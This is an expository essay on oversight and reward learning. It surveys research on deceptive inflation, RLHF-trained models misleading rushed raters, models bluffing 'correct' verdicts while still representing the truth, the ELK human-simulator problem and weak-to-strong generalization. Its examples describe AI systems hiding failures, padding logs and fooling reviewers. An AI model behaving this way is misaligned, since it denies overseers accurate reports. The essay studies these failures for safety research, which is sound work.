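Suppose a rater assesses the coding assistant from its log and never opens the code. The assistant can repair half of the functions it receives. In each case it can behave in one of two ways. G is what the result is really worth to the user, and G_obs is what the rater expects it to be worth after reading the log.

| Behaviour | What the rater sees | G | G_obs |
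|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function, writes a short log | Short log, no errors | 10 | 8 |
| Repairs the function, logs every check at length | Long log, no errors | 9 | 9 |
| Fails and reports the error | Error message | 2 | 2 |
| Fails and hides the error | Short log, no errors | 0 | 8 |

The long log is worth one point less because it takes longer to read. A reported failure is worth 2 because the user can look for help elsewhere. The rater can't tell from a short log without errors whether the repair worked, but believes there is an 80% chance that it did, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

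The best assistant for the user writes short logs and reports its failures. Averaged over both kinds of job, its true value is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, though the rater puts it at (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Training on the rater's judgements favours whichever behaviour has the higher G_obs, so the resulting assistant writes long logs when it succeeds and hides its errors when it fails. The rater values this assistant at (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5, but its true value is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5.

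Lang and colleagues define two errors for any sequence of events, the amount by which the rater overestimates it and the amount by which the rater underestimates it:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)  and  E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

In the example, training raises the average E⁺ from 0 to 4, because the rater now takes every hidden failure for a probable success. This is what the paper calls deceptive inflation, an increase in overestimation that also makes the policy look better. Training also lowers the average E⁻ from 1 to 0. The rater no longer undervalues good repairs, but the assistant achieves this by making users read logs they don't need. The paper calls this overjustification, a reduction in underestimation that lowers true value. Both can happen without the assistant intending anything.

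They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever feedback of this kind leads training away from the best policy, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater. For any policy, the average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best raises the average of G_obs and lowers the average of G. The difference between them increases, so average overestimation must rise, average underestimation must fall, or both.

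Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the rater is generous, since it assumes the rater weighs possibilities and chooses almost rationally, which real people often don't. The problem would vanish if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves. After the training in the example, a short log without errors always means a hidden failure, so a rater who knew this would score it 0. Lang and colleagues consider such exact knowledge unrealistic, but the example does suggest that raters should learn how a policy has changed during training, and not rate its outputs using expectations formed from an earlier version.

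Another answer is to reinterpret the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people approved because it looked like a grasp. If developers know that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as feedback on grasping rather than on what the hand actually did.

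Lang and Forré describe the rater's values as a sum over features. Each feature has a worth, and the value of an outcome is the worth of each feature multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The rater's score uses the same worths, but multiplies them by how strongly the rater *believes* the features to be present. Let w be the worth of a working function, l the worth of a long log and f the worth of a reported failure. With the beliefs given above, the rater's three scores mean:

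- short log: 0.8w = 8
- long log: w + l = 9
- error message: f = 2

The solution is w = 10, l = −1 and f = 2. A hidden failure has none of the three features, so it is worth 0, and a repair with a short log is worth 10. The developers have recovered every number in the G column from feedback that was wrong about half of the rows. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater complete when it leaves no ambiguity of this sort. This happens, for example, when the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate the features. If the rater had seen only short logs, the scores would provide no information about l or f.

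The method depends on knowing what raters believe. If the developers put the rater's confidence in short logs at 90% instead of 80%, they get w ≈ 8.9 and l ≈ 0.1, and conclude that users slightly enjoy long logs. Training would still discourage hidden failures, but the padding would return. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify a person's features exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and they suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. The proposal is still theoretical, and it again depends on possession, because those representations must translate into the features that people use.

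### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can make mistakes even when they have all the relevant information. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a policy with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human judgement. The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even for the time, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure current systems.

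In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience in reading work had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Reliable answers came from readers without a time limit for the first task and from an average of 34 tests per program for the second.

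For the questions, the researchers trained the policy against reward models built on human judgements. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they designed a reward that imitated the raters. People in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. The reward correlated with human raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

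After training, people approved the outputs more often, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while the outputs were hardly more often correct. The raters' own error rates rose in every condition:

| Task and reward | Human error before training | Human error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
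| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, raters were less accurate than random guessing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points on the programs. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read and failed in places where people seldom looked.

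The accuracy of labels therefore depends partly on the policy that produces the outputs. The same people, under the same time limits, gave worse labels because the policy had changed. If a developer measures the raters' accuracy only at the start of training, the measurement may not hold for the later policy. However, Wen and colleagues had reliable answers for every question and program, and the hopeful argument recommends training on those answers. Their result is evidence against using rushed raters and thin tests as checks, but not against checkable outcomes in general.

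Asking raters later can bring their feedback closer to a checkable outcome. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a method from 2025, collects feedback after raters have seen an output's consequences, which an AI model can simulate if waiting for them would take too long. Raters then have to guess less about how things will turn out, so a policy gains less from making the consequences look promising. This should help a good deal with programs, since failures on ordinary inputs will show up in use. It helps less with the questions about a passage, where a wrong answer may have no noticeable consequences. Simulated consequences are only as accurate as the simulator, and real ones depend partly on luck, as with the harmless leap-year fault.

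### Rewarding a verdict that nobody has confirmed

The tests people write are incomplete. However careful people are, a test can show that a program is wrong, but no finite set of ordinary tests can show that it is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out how this asymmetry affects a model in training.

In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a Python function was BUGGY or CORRECT. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong, which a program can confirm. If it answers CORRECT, it supplies no evidence and nobody confirms the answer. A confirmed counterexample earns a reward of r, and CORRECT earns b. On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, the honest attempt earns more on average only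 when pr > b.

Suppose that both rewards are 1 and that a model gives eight answers about one buggy function. It answers CORRECT four times, earning 1 each time, and BUGGY four times. Three of the BUGGY answers include a working counterexample and earn 1, while the fourth earns 0. The mean reward is 0.875. Bottman and Oblomkov don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so each CORRECT answer gets an advantage of +0.125 and the four BUGGY answers get a total of 3 × 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards calling the function correct, even though it is buggy. If r, the reward for a working counterexample, is raised to 2, the mean becomes 1.25, the BUGGY answers get a total advantage of +1, and training pushes the model towards calling the function buggy.

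The simple threshold needs a correction because the training set also contains correct functions. Learning to answer CORRECT on these makes the model more likely to give the same answer on buggy ones. A training step therefore makes the model more honest only when p̃r/b > 1 + κ. Here p̃ is the success rate on the functions where the model's verdict still varies, and κ is the strength of the spillover from correct functions to buggy ones. The spillover starts large and shrinks as the model's verdicts on the correct functions become consistent, so in a run just above the simple threshold, honesty can fall before it rises. On code, it fell almost to zero before recovering.

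The "race" in the title happens just below the threshold, where bluffs displace honest attempts while practice makes honest attempts better. Bottman and Oblomkov demonstrated this on logic problems by comparing real checking with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that both gave the same average reward at the start. With pr/b at 0.95, the share of honest attempts fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with real checking, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. Across seven set-ups, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse.

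Rewarding honesty more heavily helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, because they had learned to report bugs everywhere. It works better to start with a large reward for confirmed counterexamples and reduce it once the model is good at finding them. On the harder logic problems, this kept a model at least 67% honest at a ratio where the same model, when trained at that ratio from the start, fell to between 4% and 15%.

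The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded the unconfirmed verdict, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training has this fault. But the conditions for it are common. Any reward for "I found no problems" creates them, and so does partial credit for a counterexample that merely looks well formed. In one set-up, the researchers fitted a simple readout of a model's internal state before training. The readout could still identify the true answer after the model had collapsed into bluffing, so the model had kept the distinction but learned from the reward not to report it.

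On the logic problems, either verdict could be backed by a proof. When the researchers rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. Developers can secure agreement in the same way, by training only on cases where somebody can confirm a yes as firmly as a no. But such cases are scarcer and tidier than the work for which people most want an evaluator, so stricter standards for labels require the evaluator to generalize further from its training cases.

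## Why correct labels do not settle which concept was learned

Even if somebody has confirmed that every label in the training data matches what the user intended, the selection premise still needs a defence, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to everything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Saul Kripke later applied the point to a person's own past. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have meant by "plus" an operation that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, and their past sums would all be the same. People settle such cases without noticing, because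 they find green and addition more natural than the alternatives. A model in training is also biased towards some concepts over others, and this bias determines which concept it learns when the labels fit more than one.

### How much each label counts

Bayes's rule shows which labels can change the outcome. Suppose that an evaluator for repairs to the date function will learn one of two concepts. The intended concept is that the repaired function gives the right count for any two dates, and the proxy is that it passes the ten tests. Before training, the odds of the intended concept to the proxy are 1:4, perhaps because passing the tests is the easier property for this model to detect. Labels are wrong 10% of the time. Each batch of labels then changes the odds as follows:

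new odds = old odds × P(labels if the intended concept is right) / P(labels if the proxy is right)

If each of a thousand repairs either works for all dates or fails one of the tests, the two concepts give the same verdict on every repair, so each label is equally probable under both. The ratio of those probabilities is 1 for each case and for the whole batch, and a million more such cases would not help distinguish the concepts.

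Now suppose the labeled examples also include two of the tables that store the ten expected answers, which are separating cases for this proxy. If a reviewer reads the code and labels both as bad, each label has a probability of 0.9 under the intended concept and 0.1 under the proxy, so each multiplies the odds in favor of the intended concept by 9. If the reviewer is fooled and labels both as good, each label divides those odds by 9.

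| Training cases | Factor | Resulting odds, intended to proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases on which the concepts agree | 1 | 1:4 |
| The same, plus two tables correctly labelled as bad | 81 | about 20:1 |
| The same, plus two tables wrongly labelled as good | 1/81 | 1:324 |

A learner that trusts its labels more shifts its odds further after each one, whether the label is right or wrong. With an error rate of 1%, two correct labels on separating cases would move the odds to about 2,450:1, and two wrong labels would move them to about 1:39,000.

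Mistakes matter most when they favour a particular proxy. If the reviewer is fooled on a fraction q of the separating cases, each case changes the log odds of the intended concept over the proxy by (1 − 2q) × ln 9 on average, so the intended concept gains as long as q is below one half. For the proxy "looks right to this reviewer", q is 1. The reviewer's label records what looked right to them, so it agrees with this proxy whenever the proxy and the intended concept differ. Every further separating case labelled by the same reviewer therefore shifts the odds towards the proxy, and only labels from another source can count against it.

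The prior odds in this example represent inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. The example is simplified, since neural networks don't calculate odds and could learn many more than two concepts. Nobody knows how to measure those odds in a real model, but the example explains why a large training set can have almost no effect on which of two concepts a network learns.

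### The diamond in the vault

The best-known study of the proxy "looks right to the reviewer" is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests. The paper describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has so many locks, sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it.

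The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. People can't follow the actions, but they can watch a predicted video and judge whether it looks good. The system learns to imitate those judgements and then searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with a camera, while the video still looks perfect.

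In such a case the predictor seems to have the information people need, because it could hardly have predicted what a hacked camera would show without representing somewhere in its calculations that the camera had been hacked. The report therefore proposes adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in situations they can't follow. This is the same plan as training an evaluator on repairs people can check and then using it on work that nobody can.

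To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Two reporters then fit the training data:

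- The direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies in the predictor's network, works out which of the person's values they correspond to, and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the list of actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
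|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Diamond | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Clumsy theft in full view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind a hacked camera | Diamond | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, the reporters give identical answers and training does not favor either. If the data also include a case like the third row, labeled with the person's mistaken answer, the human simulator fits better. Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since the labels came from a person watching a video.

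Very few labeling mistakes could be enough to favor the wrong reporter. If training needs 10,000 examples to learn the direct translator, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. If it needs a billion, the error rate may have to be near one in a billion. The report suggests penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, and finding the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly so that people can check them again. According to the report, mistakes will probably be easier to deal with than the tie between the two reporters. Yudkowsky, in an earlier discussion of the same problem, was more worried about the mistakes.

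Correct labels can fail to settle which concept was learned even when the concept is clear and no values are in dispute. The report covers only questions with a plain answer, which the model understands and has the relevant information to answer. The problem does depend on the labels having no direct link to the fact in question. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) isolates this condition using the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in a weather report, but the developers never observe the sunshine itself, so their feedback cannot reflect it directly.

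### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

ARC's researchers work by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would still produce the human simulator. The situation has to be coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely.

The builder can get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewer, and then label the video. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the viewer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The correct label therefore separates the two reporters, which is the kind of case needed in the Bayesian example.

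The breaker then proposes a better simulator that imitates a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulator matches all the operator's labels, but it would miss an attack based on physical effects that no person understands. The builder can then give people AI assistants to improve their understanding, so that the operator can label cases that no unaided person could. But training a predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that people can follow, even with help. In that case, the predictor would still contain information that the assisted people lacked, and a reporter that imitates those people would fit all the labels.

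The same sequence could occur with the date function. Hidden tests would expose an evaluator that scores repairs by the ten visible tests, but not one that predicts whether a thorough tester would find a fault. Each step is still an improvement because the remaining proxy disagrees with the intended concept in fewer cases, and it might be good enough for ordinary programs. The cases where they still disagree matter most when a policy can find faults that no tester would look for.

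Other fixes try to break the tie without more data, for example by penalizing complexity. This penalty favors the direct translator only if its mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones is simpler than the human simulator's full model of how people reason. The mapping gets more complex as the predictor does. If the predictor describes the world as atoms, or as the fields of fundamental physics, even "how many people are in the room" becomes a complicated function of its variables. The human simulator stays the same size, because people's reasoning hasn't changed.

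Penalizing computation looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, and the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to infer from the video what a human would believe. The breaker replies that the inferences in the training cases may take the simulator little computation. Harder questions don't always help, since neither reporter could answer a very hard one, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than their others and left open whether a carefully chosen set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

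A related fix penalizes the reporter for using the predictor's late calculations. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that uses the video should be penalized more than one that reads the diamond's location directly. But suppose a robber first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if the theft is certain to go unnoticed. Once the camera is hacked, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops at the first settled answer will say that the diamond is safe.

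In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family rewards reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. This should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because if two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, only the translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It lists the explanations a person would consider possible given the video, picks one at random, and answers as if that explanation were true. Its answers vary a great deal but do not depend on what happened to the diamond.

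A stronger version requires the answers to help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers might not help much, but a reporter can encode useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simple forms of this trick, because defeating those proposals required a more pessimistic assumption about the world.

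Another prize-winning idea resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because each later change is small. Developers would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and require each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. With a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. But when a predictor starts to develop a completely new way of predicting, the reporter needs a new component to translate it, and adding a simulator for that part may be simpler. Whether the reporter is honest would then depend on how the predictor happens to store the information.

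Some entrants proposed training on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful overseers and extrapolating to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is, across a range of quality, and in deployment they ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had objected to the earlier proposals because a model might learn to imitate an overseer who was somewhat better than any in the data but could still be fooled. If the training data also identifies the overseer behind each label, the model may learn where its labels come from, and then behave unpredictably when asked about an overseer who could never have produced a label.

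Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. Where that is false, several of the fixes would work, and some might not be needed.

### What ARC tried next

A year after its first report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* to ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, instead of asking the reporter where the diamond is. In the training cases, the predicted image stays the same from one moment to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the image stays the same because somebody built the replica to match. A method that could explain the predictor's output in terms of its internal calculations could flag the swap as abnormal, even if nobody understood how the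 robber did it.

The equivalent for an evaluator would be to notice that a solution got a high score in an unusual way. A real repair passes the ten tests because it calculates every date correctly, while a table passes because it contains the answers. The evaluator could flag that difference without having a label for every kind of cheating.

The proposal depends on a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not found. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on estimating how a network will behave from its internal parameters, without running it on sample inputs. This work may eventually help find rare failures, but whether a model has learned the translator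 or the simulator is as unresolved as it was in 2021.

### What feedback can identify in principle

The vault is a thought experiment, but mathematical results on reward learning make a related point about simpler systems, under explicit assumptions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited feedback of a given kind.

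A source of feedback can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns all the data that R would produce. If the true reward is R*, a learner with unlimited data can narrow the possibilities only to the reward functions R for which f(R) = f(R*). The remaining ambiguity does no harm if all of those reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. Whether a source of feedback is adequate therefore depends on what the learned reward will be used for.

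Suppose a learned reward gives the coding assistant 5 extra points whenever it opens a file and subtracts them when it closes the file. If we ignore the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards, every job in which the assistant closes all its files has the same total as before. Comparing complete jobs therefore doesn't reveal the extra points, and they don't change which way of doing the job is best.

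Comparisons can also be more informative when raters are inconsistent. Under the formula reward models use, a rater who chooses output A over B 82% of the time reveals that A's score is 1.5 higher. A rater who chose A every time would reveal only that A is better, not by how much. The size of the difference matters when an assistant weighs a small chance of a large gain against a large chance of a small one. This inference requires raters to make mistakes in exactly the pattern the formula describes, which real raters are unlikely to do.

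The harmful ambiguities appear when the learned reward has to transfer to new conditions. Suppose developers learn a reward by watching which actions an expert chooses. One action is a quick patch that works half the time in the training environment. The true reward is 10 when the patch works and 0 when it doesn't, so the action is worth 5 on average. A reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure has the same average and would lead to the same choices. Now move to an environment where the patch works 90% of the time:

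| Reward if it works | Reward if it fails | Average in training (works 50%) | Average in new environment (works 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| −126.25 | 136.25 | 5 | −100 |

We can choose the two numbers so that the average stays at 5 in training but takes any value we like in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that if the feedback depends only on the average consequences of actions, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment has different probabilities from the old one.

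The theorem gives one reason for optimism about checkable outcomes, because a rater who sees what happened and compares a successful patch with a failed one can rule out the second and third rows at once. But even perfect comparisons of outcomes give the learner no information about situations that cannot arise in the training environment. Combining sources with different blind spots provably reduces the ambiguity, and the paper suggests collecting data from several environments.

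These results assume that the environment is fully observable and has a finite number of states, and that the learner has a correct model of how its feedback arises. The learner is worse off when raters are fooled or facts are hidden, as in the vault. The theorems show that the data won't prevent a learner from choosing a bad reward function among those that fit, but they don't predict that it will choose one.

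### Separating preferences from mistakes

A learner cannot tell from the labels alone which ones are mistaken and should be discounted. Suppose a reviewer approves the repair that skips 29 February. The reviewer may have wanted right counts and missed the fault. They may instead have wanted leap days left out and checked the code perfectly, or wanted wrong counts and been so bad at reviewing that they approved the opposite of what they wanted.

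Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that behaves the same way whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of how a person acts in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

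Scientists face the same difficulty whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program for a reviewer's whole behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair of planner and reward yields that behaviour once a short instruction applies one to the other, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

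- The reviewer wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The reviewer is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, at every moment.
- The reviewer wants to avoid everything they do and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

Adding a line or two to the program for the behaviour is enough to write down any of these planner-reward pairs. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

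A preference for simplicity would favour absurd accounts of the reviewer if the sensible account were longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer, but don't prove it. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't determine these details, because judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even within one person from one occasion to another.

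The proof assumes a computer language in which operations like "choose the highest-scoring action" are short. It also concerns program length, which may be quite different from what neural network training favours. But its second absurd pair is close to ordinary practice. Developers often fit a reward model to reviewers' choices and treat every consistent choice as a preference. If reviewers consistently choose programs that skip 29 February, the model will learn that they like such programs.

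To avoid this, somebody has to add what the paper calls normative assumptions, which state what counts as a mistake and can't be deduced from behaviour alone. These needn't be controversial. Developers make one when they trust a reviewer's verdict after an hour over the same reviewer's verdict after a minute, and another when they let a test result overrule an opinion. Lang and Forré's method, which corrects feedback with a model of what raters believe, also depends on such assumptions. People must already share many of them, since they regularly agree about when somebody has acted against their own interests. A language model's training data contains many such judgements, and developers can choose to rely on them.

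### Worst cases and typical cases

A counterexample of the kind the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses shows that a training method could fail, but doesn't show that it usually fails or ever has. ARC chose this standard out of concern that a method that works on today's models might stop working, with little warning, on much more capable ones. ARC acknowledges that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

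The original report calls it plausible that simple training on easy questions will produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. The Alignment Research Center later described several small test problems, such as a grid world with a robber, two cameras and a pressure plate, and in none of them did it see much reason to think that a model would learn to simulate a person more easily than to report honestly. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

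The possession premise also gives a positive reason to expect selection. If it holds, training only has to make the score depend on a concept the model already has, which should be easier than building a new mechanism. In the Bayesian example, this would mean prior odds much better than 1:4. If the odds started at 1,000:1, a million cases on which the concepts agree would leave them unchanged, and the tie that troubled ARC would have a satisfactory answer.

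This argument is good, but the model also knows how reviewers react, so the proxy may be just as readily available. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained together with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse such knowledge. Which concept is easier to compute probably depends on the case. Recognizing the table as a cheat takes almost no effort. Finding the missing 29 February requires working through the calendar, while predicting that the reviewer will approve tidy code takes little effort. We should therefore expect selection to be less reliable in the cases where people most need help.

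An initial advantage for the intended concept also protects better against labels that fit both concepts equally well than against wrong labels. Suppose an ideal learner starts with odds of 1,000:1 in favour of the intended concept, and labels are wrong 10% of the time. Four cases where the concepts disagree and the reviewer is fooled would lower those odds to about 1:7. Real training is less sensitive than this, and Christiano and colleagues say they would be in a very good position if the intended reporter had the initial advantage, because developers could then search for the few examples that favoured the unintended one.

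They advise anyone who had to deploy a powerful system soon to train many reporters, with different data and different penalties, and to reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where a person would see nothing wrong is unlikely to be simulating that person. The method needs only one reporter that noticed the problem, provided that nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or disagree for the sake of it. Experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces such reporters.

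## Experiments on generalizing from easy cases to hard ones

Researchers cannot measure an evaluator's accuracy on cases that nobody can check, so they use cases with known answers as substitutes. They withhold those answers while training the evaluator, then use them to score it. In easy-to-hard experiments, the evaluator learns from correct labels on easy cases and is tested on hard ones. In weak-to-strong experiments, it learns from a less capable model's labels, some of which are wrong, and researchers test whether it becomes more accurate than that model.

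### Learning from a weaker teacher

The weak-to-strong experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between its teacher and that ceiling:

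PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose a small model correctly judges 60% of repairs to the date function, and a large model trained on correct labels correctly judges 80%. If the large model reaches 70% when trained only on the small model's labels, it recovers 10 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the PGR is 0.5. If it reaches only 60%, the PGR is 0.

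The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The results were worst on the task that matters most here, which used the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 10% would judge 62% of the repairs correctly, though it is capable of judging 80% correctly.

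A student could fit its labels perfectly by predicting its teacher's answers, much like the human simulator in the vault example, and its PGR would then be zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, which suggests that the right answers were easier for them to learn than the teacher's peculiar mistakes.

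An extra term in the training objective made use of that tendency by strengthening the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method depends on the student's initial leaning, so a student that already leaned towards a proxy would presumably become more confident in the proxy.

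For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the true answers. Burns and colleagues did not establish why reward modelling was so much harder than the language benchmarks. Preferences between chat answers mix several qualities, so a weak teacher's labels may identify any single concept less clearly.

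The experiment may also make the method look better than it is. Training would have taught GPT-4 little about the errors small language models make, but models trained on human writing learn a great deal about the errors people make. Human errors may therefore be easier to imitate than a small model's. Many of the benchmark tasks had probably also appeared in some form in the pretraining data, which would have given the student examples of competent people doing them.

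### AI agents take up the problem

Theorists have since tried to explain the effect. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses reward-model learning and treats the teacher's labels as a way of drawing out a feature the strong model already has. In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on the practical problem.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, both small open models. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, about 800 hours in total, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings, at a cost of around $18,000. Their best method reached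 a PGR of 0.97.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each label. It first asks the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how the teacher's error rate varies with features such as the teacher's confidence, and combines the two opinions by Bayes's rule. Suppose the student is 80% sure that answer A is better, while the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time in such cases, the odds for A are

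(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7

so the corrected label still favours A, with a probability of 73%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability of A falls to 31%. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions then serve to estimate the teacher's errors again.

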